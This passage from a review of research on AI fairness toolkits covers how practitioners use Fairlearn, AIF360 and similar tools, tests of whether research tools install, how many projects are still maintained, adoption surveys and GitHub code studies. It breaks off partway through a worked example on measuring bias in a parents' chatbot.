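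People with different educations sometimes asked different questions. A participant trained in industrial design wanted to map the hospital's existing process, find out where a model would fit and talk to the people who would use it. Three people with long experience of machine learning but no fairness training compared the model's performance across subgroups without knowing the term "equalized odds".

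Learning materials could also mislead. Some practitioners had taken the advice to concentrate on data quality so much to heart that they did not see how a model's design could create unfairness. Others understood "bias" only in its statistical sense. One gave the example of noise from a particular blood pressure machine, which is relevant to unequal treatment only if the machine is used more for one group than another.

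Employers limited what even a well-informed practitioner could do. Participants said their organisations often set no requirements about harm and gave them no time to investigate it, and very few could say who was responsible. Many said they could point out a problem but that whoever had asked for the model would decide whether to deploy it. One recalled telling a manager that a service should recommend music worth listening to, and being told that such ideas were idealistic because the company was "all about revenue".

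Balayn and colleagues could not observe these pressures, because participants worked alone on an invented project with no boss or client. But the participants' accounts match what Holstein and colleagues had heard several years earlier from a separate group of practitioners on product teams.

### The worker that toolkit designers imagine

Toolkit documentation rarely prepares practitioners for such an employer. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits to find out what work they support and who is supposed to do it. The title refers to James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*, which describes how governments reduce local life to standard measurements in order to administer it. Wong and his co-authors argue that toolkits simplify ethics in a similar way. To be usable anywhere, a toolkit has to leave out much of what is particular to each place,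 and its users must put that back themselves.

The researchers searched for toolkits in May and June 2021, partly by typing phrases such as "AI fairness toolkit" into Google, as a practitioner might. From 57 candidates they chose 27 that varied in form and showed some sign of use. These included Fairlearn, AIF360 and the What-If Tool, but also worksheets, checklists and sets of cards, so not all the findings apply to software libraries. Each researcher read a third of the toolkits closely, and together they grouped passages into themes.

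They found that most toolkits present ethics as technical work for individual data scientists and engineers. Many also urge these workers to involve other people, such as patients or community groups, but few explain how to find them, what to ask, or what to do if a manager objects. One checklist tool addresses developers who "have influence over how data science gets done". The participants at Delft who could only report problems to the model's owner had little such influence. Only one of the 27 toolkits offered resources for workplace organising, through which employees might gain more influence.

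Wong and colleagues hold toolkits to standards set in the toolkits' own documentation, not to a general rule that software libraries must cover office politics. Fairlearn's developers, for example, describe fairness as a sociotechnical problem, meaning one that involves people and institutions as well as software, yet most of the work the library supports is technical.

Wong and colleagues read documentation and did not observe users, so they can show what designers emphasised but not what practitioners took from it. A data scientist may ignore the documentation, or may work in a team that already knows how to consult patients. Wong and colleagues say they are not calling for people to abandon toolkits. They recommend more support for non-technical work, help with involving people from other backgrounds, and treating ethics as a matter for collective action instead of individual conscience.

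### Whether toolkits narrow attention

Participants in Balayn and colleagues' study disagreed about whether toolkits encourage a checkbox culture. Fifty-five percent of the more experienced practitioners raised concerns, which could mean 11 of the 20 toolkit users or six of the 11 with the most experience. One predicted that people would misuse fairness metrics because many do not know the definitions. Another said that toolkits "would constrain your view if you're using them blindly."

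Noritsyna reports a use close to what they feared. Some senior data scientists valued having a third party they could rely on to confirm to clients or managers that a model was fair. No toolkit can confirm that. Fairlearn's developers, Weerts and colleagues, write that it is impossible to guarantee fairness or fully "de-bias" a system, and advise users to work out what fairness means in their setting before applying the library. Clients who see only a chart with Microsoft's or IBM's name on it are unlikely to read that advice.

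Other participants thought toolkits had the opposite effect. One said the biggest benefit of toolkits was "helping practitioners realize that this is not a topic" with a fixed recipe. A practitioner who sees a long list of metrics that cannot all be satisfied may learn that fairness requires a choice, which they might not have realized without the toolkit.

The before-and-after comparison supports this reply more than the article's title suggests. If toolkits narrowed attention, newcomers should have mentioned fewer of the wider harms after the tutorial, but Balayn and colleagues saw no such decline. Most newcomers had not been thinking about fairness before the tutorial, so they had little attention to narrow. Several people did stop at the metrics, which is a good reason not to treat a toolkit as sufficient training, but this does not show that they would have thought harder without one.

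The fear could still prove right over a longer period, in ways that a two-hour interview with one person would not reveal. For example, a company that adopts a toolkit might cancel its ethics workshops, or a manager might accept a metric instead of a conversation with patients.

Balayn and colleagues suggest adding warnings, attention checks and training to toolkits, but note that these could become new formalities. Harrison and colleagues' experiment partly supports that concern, since continuous warnings led people to stop using race and gender but barely changed their use of ZIP code.

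## Whether the tools install and are maintained, 2024 to 2025

Deng and colleagues and Balayn and colleagues both observed practitioners working in notebooks that the researchers had prepared, so the practitioners did not have to get the software running first. A data scientist who wants to try a tool has to do this without help. In *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024) tried to install and use 41 free fairness-testing tools and succeeded with only five.

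### Two hours with each tool

The 41 tools came from a list that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compiled for *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 research papers. Fairness testing means running software to find where it falls short of a required standard of fairness. Many of the tools generate test cases to do this. Themis, for example, generates random records and checks whether the model gives the same answer for people who differ only in a sensitive attribute. With the tutoring model, it might create a student with low grades, change only the student's sex and report a problem if the model no longer offers tutoring.

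Two researchers independently tested every tool on the list. A tool passed if they could install and use it within two hours, from its own instructions or with help from its research paper. Nguyen and colleagues set this limit to imitate a software tester exploring a tool for possible use at work. The two researchers excluded tools with outdated programming languages, broken links, inadequate instructions or conflicts between dependencies (the other packages a tool needs). A third researcher combined the results, and the team settled disagreements in a meeting.

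They then assessed the five successful tools on installation, interface, documentation, updates and versatility, meaning the range of data that a tool can handle.

| Tool | Purpose | Documentation | Last update | Versatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTDD | Finds and removes unfair features | Lacks detail, but the research paper helps | 2022 | Specific datasets, one sensitive attribute at a time |
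| Fairea | Weighs fairness against accuracy | Good | 2021 | Data must be in a particular folder |
| Scikit-fairness | Measures and reduces unfairness | Good, with its own website | Regular updates | Various datasets |
| FairRepair | Makes decision trees and random forests fairer | Good | 2022 | Slow with large datasets |
| RULER | Trains fairer neural networks | Gives commands with little explanation | 2022 | Slow to run |

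Nguyen and colleagues rated all five tools as easy or very easy to install, but tools that were hard to install never reached this stage. They rated four of the interfaces as not user-friendly because people operate them by typing commands, and scikit-fairness as "somewhat" user-friendly because it can display comparisons between models. Testers used to graphical programs might agree with these interface ratings, but data scientists might not, since Deng and colleagues' participants liked typed commands as long as they resembled scikit-learn's.

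Nguyen and colleagues concluded that most of the tools suit research better than industry and that scikit-fairness was the most effective. They judged effectiveness by how well a tool could support a tester's work, and did not measure whether any of the tools made a model fairer.

### Scikit-fairness and the two programs called Aequitas

The tool that came out best is almost certainly Fairlearn. Chen and colleagues list it as "scikit-fairness" but cite Fairlearn's website. A separate package also had that name, and its *scikit-fairness* page on piwheels, a Python package index, lists only version 0.0.1, from March 2020. Its developers later gave it up because they "felt it better to merge" with Fairlearn, according to their note on the *Scikit-Fairness* page of Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects.

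Nguyen and colleagues describe a tool with 15 versions, regular updates and a new version coming soon. This roughly fits Fairlearn, which had 17 full releases by the end of 2023 and another in October 2024, according to its piwheels page. The tool they describe cannot be the package with one release.

A reader who follows the recommendation and runs `pip install scikit-fairness` will be requesting the abandoned package. *Bita* (2025), a paper about a chat assistant for fairness testing, also lists Scikit-fairness, alongside AIF360, as a framework that covers several stages of a project.

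Two programs are also named "Aequitas". The one on the list is a test generator, which searches for individuals whom a model treats unfairly. It was one of the 36 tools that failed, but its failure is not evidence about the other Aequitas, the audit toolkit that Dong and colleagues' participants used. *Aequitas Flow* (2024) introduced a new release of the audit toolkit in the same year as Nguyen and colleagues' study.

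Few of the 41 tools are fairness toolkits of the kind practitioners had used in the earlier studies. Chen and colleagues describe only three, AIF360, Fairlearn and LinkedIn's LiFT, as examining and mitigating bias across the data, the training program and the finished model. Most of the others are code from individual research projects. Research teams often write such code to produce a paper's results and have little reason to maintain it afterwards. Chen and colleagues' link for one tool, I&D, leads to a site where researchers share code anonymously, usually for peer review.

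The five-out-of-41 result is therefore mainly about research code. Only one of the three general toolkits passed, but three is too few to generalize from.

### Why AIF360 may have failed

AIF360's failure is puzzling because LTDD, one of the five successful tools, depends on it. Nguyen and colleagues list `aif360` among the packages they installed for LTDD and call that installation easy, so at least one of them seems to have installed AIF360. SourceForge's *AIF360 v0.6.0 Release Notes* (2024) date from February of that year, so the project was still active then.

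The article does not give a reason for each of the 36 exclusions, but AIF360's installation instructions on Ecosyste.ms' *aif360* page suggest some possible reasons. The basic command installs everything needed for the metrics. Some mitigation algorithms need additional packages, such as TensorFlow for adversarial debiasing, and one algorithm may require Windows users to install Microsoft's C++ build tools first. To run the example notebooks, a user has to copy the whole project, install more packages, download the datasets and put them in the right folders.

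AIF360 also needs specific versions of many packages, which may conflict with those a user already has. Its developers strongly recommend a virtual environment, a separate installation of Python that keeps one project's packages from interfering with another's. They support Python 3.8 to 3.11, but not 3.12, which was released in October 2023.

LTDD probably needs only the basic installation. A researcher who tried to install every part of AIF360, or who used the newest Python, could easily have spent two hours on error messages. The web address may also have been a problem, since Chen and colleagues cite an older one for AIF360 than the project now uses. Readers cannot tell which of these explanations, if any, is right.

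Other studies show that people can use AIF360 once it is running. Students in Johnson and colleagues' study completed homework with it, and Balayn and colleagues found nine practitioners who already knew it. Neither study measured how long it took to install, so they don't rule out a frustrating installation.

### What the limit and the evaluators decided

A two-hour limit is reasonable for a tester comparing ten tools, but short for a bank that has to document the fairness of its lending and could give an engineer a week. Some of the 36 tools would probably have passed with more time. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how close each one came, so readers cannot distinguish a tool with a dead link from one that needed another half hour to install.

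Whether a tool passes also depends on who is trying it. LTDD ran only after someone made what Nguyen and colleagues call "minor syntax fixes" to its code. A tester who could not make them would have recorded a failure, and a more experienced Python programmer might have got some of the failed tools to run. The four members of the team were a junior software practitioner in government, a software engineering researcher, a senior data scientist and a testing specialist who had worked mainly on mobile apps. They do not say which two of them tried the tools, and they acknowledge that their expertise limits the findings.

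Nguyen and colleagues call their method heuristic evaluation, although they took their criteria from research on software-testing tools instead of using the usual usability principles. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, introduced the method and showed its main weakness. In four experiments, individual evaluators found only between 20 and 51 percent of the usability problems in an interface. Combining several evaluators' lists helps. If each evaluator has a 35 percent chance of noticing a given problem, independently of the others, the chances for two and for five evaluators are:

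1 − 0.65² ≈ 0.58

1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.88

The real improvement would be smaller if some problems were hard for everyone to see. Experts can also disagree about how serious a problem is, as *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025) points out. According to *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), usability specialists who know the system tend to find more problems than people without that experience.

These weaknesses affect the ratings of interfaces and documentation more than the basic result, because whether a program runs is less a matter of opinion than whether its instructions are clear. Even if AIF360 and ten other tools had been wrongly excluded, 25 of the 41 would still have failed. Someone who picks a tool from the research literature may well not get it working in the first afternoon.

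### How many projects are still active

Code can stop working even if nobody touches it, because the packages it depends on change. In late 2022, for example, the numerical library NumPy removed several long-used names for basic number types, such as `np.int`. A fairness tool that still used one of them would fail with the new version until somebody edited the tool or installed an older version of NumPy. It therefore helps to know how many projects have someone maintaining them.

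Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, examined the public GitHub records of fairness tool projects. They started with tools from an earlier study, collected search terms from them, such as "AI fairness" and "bias mitigation", and considered the first ten GitHub results for each term. Some searches returned thousands of results, so the study may have missed projects. The collection also includes projects that wouldn't usually be considered fairness toolkits, such as Deon, which provides an ethics checklist but does no calculations.

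The researchers called a project active if it had at least one commit (a recorded change to its files) in the previous six months. Inactive projects had shown little activity for two years or had maintainers who said they had stopped work. A project was archived if its owners had made it read-only. To classify the fairness projects, the researchers trained a model on 1,003 repositories that earlier researchers had labelled. The model used features such as the numbers of commits and contributors.

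The model classified 32.2 percent of the projects as active and 62.7 percent as inactive, and another 5.1 percent were archived. The article gives the size of the collection as 50, 61 and 62 in different places, but these percentages fit a total of 59, with 19 active, 37 inactive and three archived projects. A later comparison in the article uses 20 active and 36 inactive projects. These discrepancies are too small to change the conclusion that about a third were active.

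The researchers measured community engagement by counting GitHub stars and watches (which users add to projects that interest them), forks (copies that users make, often to build on) and pull requests (proposed changes). AIF360 had 838 forks and Fairlearn had 418. Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox had 361, but its maintainers accepted 637 pull requests in 2022. Industry projects generally attracted the most engagement, while most projects from universities and individuals had only occasional pull requests.

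Active projects had about 14 more contributors than inactive ones on average, and significantly more issues (problem reports and requests) and pull requests. Some of this difference results from the labelling, because the model classified projects as active or inactive using these same features. The comparison therefore doesn't show that having more contributors keeps a project active.

Mim and colleagues also state that 53 percent of the projects became inactive within their first three years, but they do not show the calculation. Many of the active projects were one to three years old. If the 53 percent is a share of all projects, it could rise if some of these newer projects become inactive before they turn three.

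*Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, by some of the same researchers, covers 62 projects and reports that 32 percent were active in 2024. It counts a project as active if it had a commit within the past year. The agreement between the two figures is not independent confirmation, because the researchers assembled both collections in much the same way and the projects overlap. Somewhat surprisingly, the looser definition did not produce a higher share.

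This second study also describes what the projects offer. Thirty of the 62 only detect bias, and the other 32 can mitigate it. Fifty-two work with classification models and 34 with regression, but only ten support language models or other text systems. A practitioner with an ordinary classifier therefore has many projects to choose from, though about two thirds of the 62 are no longer maintained.

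The standard for "active" is also low, since correcting a single typo could count as a commit. Mim and colleagues treat AIF360 as active, but a snapshot of its Ecosyste.ms record shows two commits in a year and 210 open issues. Issues had taken an average of five months to close, so a user who reports a package conflict might wait a long time for an answer.

You also can't tell whether a tool will install from whether it is maintained. AIF360 was still receiving updates in 2024 but failed Nguyen and colleagues' test. LTDD, Fairea, FairRepair and RULER passed, although they had received no updates since 2021 or 2022. Those four may be harder to install now because Python and its packages have changed since the test.

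### Problems that an inspection finds cheaply

An engineer can find a broken link in a minute, and can find a missing instruction by following the installation guide on a clean computer. These checks need no participants, and one person can examine dozens of tools. Developers can automate part of the work by having a program install the tool and run its tests after every change. AIF360's developers do this, and their 2024 release notes mention adding Python 3.10 to the versions they test.

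These checks do not show how people will use a tool that works. Suppose an engineer at the school district finds that Fairlearn installs with one command, has clear documentation and was updated recently, so it passes. A colleague then uses it to compare boys with girls, because the table has a column for sex, and finds almost no gap. The colleague has chosen the wrong groups to compare, and the model may still be missing many struggling students who speak another language at home.

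The colleague might also think a demographic parity difference of 0.20 means that the model treats 20 percent of students unfairly. An inspector who already knows what the number means may not notice that the output is easy to misread this way.

A careful inspector can find some places where users are likely to make mistakes, such as a function that accepts a column of labels without requiring the user to specify which value is the favourable outcome. But researchers have to observe users to learn how many get it wrong and whether a warning would help.

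## Who adopts the toolkits and what their code shows, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers asked practitioners whether and why they use fairness toolkits and searched public code for examples of their use. Many survey respondents said they had experience with a toolkit. Over a thousand public code projects import one, but about half are teaching material or research experiments, and very few apply a model to a practical problem.

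### What predicts the intention to use a toolkit

In *From Expectation to Habit* (2024), Voria, Lambiase and colleagues surveyed 181 people about what leads them to adopt fairness toolkits. They used the second version of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT2), which is meant to explain why people take up a new technology. According to this theory, use depends on intention, habit and available support. Intention depends on habit, support and several beliefs about the technology.

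Researchers cannot observe a belief directly, so they estimate it from answers to several questions. Voria and colleagues, for example, measured "effort expectancy" by asking people to rate six statements about ease of use on a scale from 1 to 7. In the theory, each belief or tendency is called a construct. Voria and colleagues left out one construct, value for money, because most fairness toolkits are free.

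Their statistical method, partial least squares structural equation modelling, has two parts. The first combines each person's answers into one score per construct. The second estimates how well some scores predict others:

intention = b₁ × expected benefit + b₂ × ease + b₃ × habit + … + error

Each coefficient b is in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary. A coefficient of 0.465 for expected benefit means that a person who scores one standard deviation higher on expected benefit, and the same on everything else, has a predicted intention 0.465 standard deviations higher. To estimate how much the coefficients could vary by chance, the researchers drew 10,000 new samples from their 181 respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculated everything each time.

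| Construct | Meaning here | Coefficient for intention | Coefficient for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | The toolkit will help me in my job | 0.465 (significant) | |
| Effort expectancy | The toolkit is easy to learn and use | 0.056 | |
| Social influence | People who matter to me think I should use it | 0.011 | |
| Hedonic motivation | Using it is enjoyable | −0.067 | |
| Facilitating conditions | I have the resources and support to use it | 0.090 | 0.091 |
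| Habit | I use it automatically | 0.323 (significant) | 0.543 (significant) |
| Behavioural intention | I intend to use it | | 0.161 (significant) |

The constructs together account for 63 percent of the variation in intention and 41 percent of the variation in use. The figure of 0.543 is probably a misprint for 0.453, because the average across the 10,000 samples was 0.455. With that correction, habit is the best predictor of use.

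People who use a toolkit every week are likely to call it a habit, so the questions almost guarantee a link between habit and use. Voria and colleagues measured use with a single question about frequency. They also asked about habit and use in the same survey, so they cannot tell whether habit leads to use or use leads to habit. They advise organisations to build toolkits into daily work so that employees develop a habit. The advice may be good, but the survey doesn't show that it would work.

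The finding about expected benefit is more informative, because it suggests that people who think a toolkit will help them are more willing to use it, whatever their colleagues think. It also fits Deng and colleagues' study, in which participants wanted help with their own field and with explaining results to others.

### Whether ease of use matters

Effort expectancy is the construct closest to usability, and its coefficient was not significant (p = 0.531). Voria and colleagues suggest that technically skilled people care more about what a toolkit does than how hard it is to use, and that toolkits may already be so simple that effort isn't an issue. These explanations have opposite implications for toolkit developers, and the second is hard to reconcile with the difficulties that Deng and colleagues observed.

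Before explaining the result, it helps to see how uncertain it is. The coefficient's standard deviation across the 10,000 samples was 0.090, which gives an approximate 95 percent interval of

0.056 ± 1.96 × 0.090, or −0.12 to 0.23

The data are therefore compatible with ease having no effect or a moderate one. If the true coefficient were 0.10, it would be statistically significant in only about one in five surveys with this precision. Expected benefit, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.63, probably matters more than ease to these respondents, but that doesn't mean ease has no effect.

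The coefficient also leaves out any effect ease has through the other constructs. A data scientist who gets a clear result from Fairlearn in ten minutes may decide the toolkit is useful, and so intend to use it. Suppose a rise of one standard deviation in ease raises expected benefit by half a standard deviation. Ease would then raise intention by 0.5 × 0.465, or about 0.23, in addition to the direct 0.056. The older Technology Acceptance Model includes this path from ease to usefulness, but UTAUT2 does not. Ease could also help a habit form, and that effect would appear in the coefficient for habit.

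The survey's sample is another problem. Voria and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and gave priority to those who knew fairness toolkits well. Anyone who had given up on AIF360 after failing to install it was unlikely to qualify. If ease of use determines who continues after first trying a toolkit, a survey of those who continued may find that ease makes little difference. Only 14 percent of respondents were data analysts, data engineers or data scientists, so many of the others may seldom have run a fairness metric themselves.

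Effort expectancy is a user's opinion of how easy a toolkit is to use. Only one of the participants Deng and colleagues observed reasoned about which metric to use, and the others might honestly have rated the toolkit as easy. A survey of perceived effort cannot detect usability problems that users do not notice.

The same caution applies to facilitating conditions, the construct closest to employer support. Its coefficient for use was also not significant, but the p-value was 0.091 and the approximate interval runs from −0.01 to 0.20. This is weak evidence against the accounts of the many practitioners who told Holstein's and Balayn's teams that their employers gave them no time for fairness.

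### Where fairness ranks among other priorities

Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering*, asked 117 practitioners to compare fairness with six other qualities of a machine-learning system, including accuracy, security and reliability. In most fields, the majority ranked fairness lower. In medicine and health they ranked it far below most of the other qualities, but in law they ranked it above accuracy.

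Respondents rated only the fields they felt confident about. The results for medicine and natural science come from 14 people, and those for economics, politics and law from 17, so one or two different answers could have changed some rankings. The general pattern is more reliable, because the 65 people who rated technical fields gave much the same answer. It also suggests why a practitioner might find a toolkit easy and still not open it, since a team that ranks accuracy first will probably spend its last week before release on accuracy.

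### Testing for bias without a toolkit

*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 professionals at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. Nine were data scientists, and the rest included testers, designers and programmers. They worked on four projects: a program that translates sign language into Portuguese text, predictive models for the energy industry, language models for education, and facial recognition.

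These teams did test for bias, but mostly with methods they improvised. They ran a model, looked at the results, adjusted it and ran it again. On the sign language project, one participant described "changing shirts, positions, and even characteristics of the participants' hands" in the images. Others generated artificial images of people missing from the data, or varied the lighting. Several relied on standard measures such as accuracy and precision.

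Standard measures can hide differences between groups that a fairness metric is meant to reveal. Suppose a facial recognition model is right about 855 of 900 light-skinned people and 50 of 100 dark-skinned people. Its overall accuracy is 90.5 percent, although it is wrong about half of the dark-skinned people. One participant warned that accuracy can mislead when the data are unbalanced. `MetricFrame` would have split the figure by group in a few lines of code, as long as the team had recorded each person's group.

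De Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that practitioners rarely use the fairness-testing tools researchers have published. That is probably true of this company, although the interviews were not designed to measure tool use. They lasted 15 to 25 minutes, and the guide asked how people identified and managed bias but named no toolkit, so someone who had once tried Fairlearn might not have thought to mention it. The researchers also used GPT-4 Omni, a language model, to pick out relevant passages from the transcripts. They checked a fifth of the extracted quotations against the originals, which could expose invented quotations but not passages the model had missed.

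The reasons for the low use are less certain. The researchers point to steep learning curves and poor documentation, citing installation tests by Nguyen and colleagues that one of the researchers had helped to run. The interviewees themselves complained of having no suitable tools. Some may never have heard of the existing toolkits, and an easier interface would not help anyone who hasn't.

Ad hoc testing also occurs outside this company. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* found inconsistent checks in its interviews, and only three participants reported using explicit fairness metrics.

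### From 1,096 repositories to 20

Evidence from code depends less on people's memories. Cannavale and colleagues searched GitHub in March 2025 for Python files and notebooks that import any of seven toolkits, including AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas. They left out the What-If Tool because people mostly use it interactively rather than through code. The search returned 1,096 repositories, which two of the researchers independently sorted by purpose.

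| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Code for repeating published experiments | 275 |
| Academic or teaching material | 258 |
| Unclassified | 197 |
| Fairness tools | 115 |
| Other | 95 |
| General machine-learning tools | 84 |
| Applied projects | 31 |
| Small practice projects | 25 |
| Copies of fairness toolkits | 15 |

Only the 31 applied projects, or 2.8 percent, seemed to be developing a model for practical use. The researchers then removed copies of other projects, a project they had counted twice, and two projects in which the toolkit appeared only in documentation or sample code. They report 20 remaining projects, but the exclusions they list would leave 21.

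The true number of applied projects is probably higher. The 197 unclassified repositories include those whose description was missing or not in English. If one in ten of them was an applied project, that would add about 20 projects and double the final sample. The search also missed all private code.

On the other hand, some of the 20 projects look like coursework, which the researchers had meant to exclude. Two belong to accounts with "IE7374" in their names, apparently a course code, and one of those names also includes "Fall2024" and "G9", probably for group 9. Eight of the 20, including these two, began between mid-September and late November 2024 and were last changed between 9 and 17 December, which fits an autumn term. A student whose assignment includes a bias check has good reason to compute a metric, hand in the work and never return to it.

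### Ninety-nine measurements and seven mitigations

Cannavale and colleagues next examined the latest version of each project and found 106 calls to toolkit functions. Of these, 99 measured or displayed bias and seven applied a mitigation algorithm. Fifty of the calls were to Fairlearn's metrics, and another 27 were to the metrics in AIF360's newer interface.

The ratio of 99 to seven exaggerates the difference, because measuring takes more calls than mitigating. If the school district calculated three metrics for sex and for home language, before and after applying one mitigation algorithm, its code could contain 12 measurement calls (3 × 2 × 2) and one mitigation call. Measurement would make up 92 percent of the calls, close to the share the researchers found, even though the district had acted on its results.

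Counting projects is more useful. Mitigation functions appeared at some point in four of the 20 projects, or 20 percent. Most projects therefore still measured without using a toolkit's mitigation algorithm, and this count is stronger evidence of that than the headline figure of 93 percent. But the share is uncertain with so few projects. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 percent interval would run from about 8 to 42 percent.

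The counts also depend on how the researchers detected a call. Their program searched for the names of toolkit functions, so it missed any function that a developer had renamed on import, such as `AdversarialDebiasing` imported as `AD`. It could also count calls to other libraries by mistake, since they may use a function name as ordinary as `ratio`. The researchers did not measure how often either error occurred. They describe their count as a reliable lower bound, which is reasonable only if false matches are rare.

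The researchers analysed the messages from 128 commits to learn why developers had added or changed these calls. A program grouped the messages into 17 topics by the words they shared, and four topics covered 76 percent of them. One of the largest, with 32 messages, was about adding or uploading files. Its typical message was "Add files via upload", the text GitHub supplies when someone uploads through the website without writing a message, so it can't be used to infer the developer's intentions. Fewer than 5 percent of the messages used words such as "debias" or "repair". This is consistent with the low number of mitigation calls, but developers who accepted the default message would not have mentioned mitigation even if it was their reason for the change.

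### How long the calls stayed

In *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, Cannavale and colleagues report that measurement functions stayed in these projects' code for a median of about 620 days and mitigation functions for about 140. Developers seldom changed either kind after adding it. The researchers conclude that teams add a metric early and leave it alone, but add mitigation late and soon remove it.

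The project dates make the first figure hard to interpret. The article lists each project's first and last commit, and only one project, KServe, ran for more than 620 days. Half of the 20 lasted about ten weeks or less, and three have all their commits on a single day. A metric cannot stay in active use for longer than its project lasted, so either KServe supplied a large share of the functions or the calculation combined dates from different projects.

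KServe is also unlike the other 19 projects in the sample. It is a platform for running other people's models and has more than 4,000 GitHub stars, while none of the others has more than two. By the researchers' own definitions, it seems closer to a general machine-learning tool than to an applied project. It is also the longest project in the sample, and the next longest lasted 603 days.

Lifetimes are also hard to compare when most of them end with the project. If nobody removed a function, the researchers counted its lifetime up to the last commit they analysed. Suppose one team adds a metric on the first day of a 700-day project, another adds a mitigation algorithm on the first day of a 70-day project, and neither team deletes anything. The recorded lifetimes are 700 and 70 days, but only because the projects differ in length. Statisticians call such lifetimes censored, and methods for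 survival data can account for this, but the comparison of medians does not.

Removals are better evidence that somebody abandoned a function. The researchers found two removals of measurement functions and two of mitigation functions, and both mitigation functions were removed within a month of being added. Because there were far fewer mitigation functions, this suggests that developers were quicker to drop them. But there were only four removals, and a team that removes a mitigation algorithm within a month may have tested it properly and found that it made the model worse.

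A call that stays in the code for years also doesn't show that anyone still runs it. A notebook that computes a demographic parity difference in its last cell may have run only once, in 2022. The researchers are right that a single early check is not enough, because a model's fairness can change as new data arrive. But they cannot tell from their evidence whether a check has been neglected or runs automatically every night, because the line stays unedited in both cases.

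### Acting on a measurement in other ways

Practitioners may have acted on the gaps they measured even if their code rarely calls a mitigation algorithm. Such an algorithm is only one possible response to a gap between groups, and often not the most sensible one. A search for `ExponentiatedGradient` would miss the other responses. Holstein and colleagues found that teams most often tried collecting more data, and that one team changed the wording of its captions. The sign language team altered its images.

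Suppose the school district finds that its model misses more struggling students in group B because teachers refer too few of them. It asks the teachers to review their lists, corrects the labels and retrains the model. The code may look the same as before, with one call to a fairness metric and none to a mitigation algorithm. The district could also choose a different model, remove a misleading column or decide not to use a model. If it abandoned the project, Cannavale and colleagues would record a short-lived repository with no mitigation.

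Sometimes the gap is too small to need a response. Some teams also mitigate bias with their own code, which Cannavale and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the low count. To find out what happened after a measurement, researchers would have to ask the developers or compare the model's results before and after later changes.

Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub in the same month and found more signs of mitigation (*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*). They looked for 13 fairness libraries and kept 204 of an initial 1,885 repositories. Those with a specific practical use contained 13 types of mitigation algorithm. Across the whole collection, the use of both measurement and mitigation had grown over time.

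Both results can be true. Das and colleagues kept repositories made for learning and exploration, where people often try several algorithms. They also dropped practical projects with only one contributor, some of which the other team might have kept. And the count of 13 algorithm types measures variety, not how many projects used any of them. The contrast mainly shows how much the answer depends on which repositories the researchers keep.

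Counting calls can also pick up projects that import a toolkit without using it to examine fairness. In one of their examples, a repository imports Google's Fairness Indicators library only to convert a file of comments into another format.

### Why reported and recorded use differ

In Ferrara and colleagues' survey, all but 21 of the 117 respondents (about 82 percent) had some experience with Fairlearn, and 60 percent had some with AIF360. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on industry, likewise reports that since 2023 practitioners have been actively adopting toolkits and adapting them to their daily work. Yet Cannavale and colleagues found only 20 applied projects in the public code they searched.

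Some of the reported experience must be slight. When Ferrara and colleagues asked at which stage of a project Fairlearn would be useful, 31 people answered that they had no idea. Only 21 had said they had no experience with it, so at least ten people claimed experience with the toolkit but could not say when to use it. The respondents were also far from typical, because the researchers recruited them through Prolific, as Voria's team later did, and kept only those who said they had worked on projects where fairness was critical. Paid respondents have a reason to claim the experience a survey asks for, so the team checked the answers carefully. It removed ten submissions with unreliable answers, which it suspected a language model had written.

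Public code has the opposite bias, because it leaves out most of the places where companies would use a toolkit. In a hypothetical group of 100 practitioners, 60 have tried Fairlearn. Of those, 40 only followed a tutorial, 19 used it on a company's private code and one used it in a public project. A survey would find that 60 percent have experience with the toolkit, while a search of GitHub would find one applied project. Both results would be correct, but neither would show that 19 people used the toolkit at work.

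This makes it hard to say how large the gap is. GitHub had nearly 150,000 public AI projects by the end of 2024, according to a company report that Cannavale and colleagues cite, and their 1,096 repositories would be about 0.7 percent of those. But many AI projects make no decisions about people and have no groups to compare. The 1,096 should be compared with the number of projects that have a fairness question to answer, and nobody has counted those.

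Das and colleagues collected 989 problem reports and 3,223 comments from the toolkits' GitHub pages, written by people who were trying to use or improve the toolkits. Users wrote about bugs and installation, asked which method they should follow, and struggled to check whether a mitigation algorithm had worked. People who have no trouble rarely file a report, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how common these difficulties are. It does show that some users still had usability problems after deciding to adopt a toolkit, a stage that Voria's model of intention does not cover.

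None of these studies compares what people say about toolkits with the code those same people write. A company could ask its data scientists how often they use a toolkit, then count the toolkit calls in its private repositories. It could also ask what they did after each measurement, which surveys about intentions and lists of function names don't show.

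## Bias measurement for language models, and assistants that run the tests

Fairlearn, AIF360 and most of the other toolkits in these studies compare groups using a table with columns for the prediction, the group and usually the correct answer. A language model that answers questions or writes letters doesn't produce these columns, so somebody has to create them before a toolkit can compute anything. The earlier studies hardly examined the difficulties of doing this. Language models can also write and run the code for a fairness analysis, which may remove some of the difficulties those studies found.

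### Deciding what counts as an outcome

Suppose the school district sets up a chatbot for parents. To test it for bias, an official asks it whether a child should have extra tutoring, 100 times giving the child a surname common in group A and 100 times one common in group B. The replies are all worded differently, so the official sorts them into four kinds.

| Reply | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
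| Recommends tutoring | 40 | 30 |
| Suggests asking the teacher | 35 | 45 |
| Advises against tutoring | 20 | 5 |
| Declines to answer | 5 | 20 |

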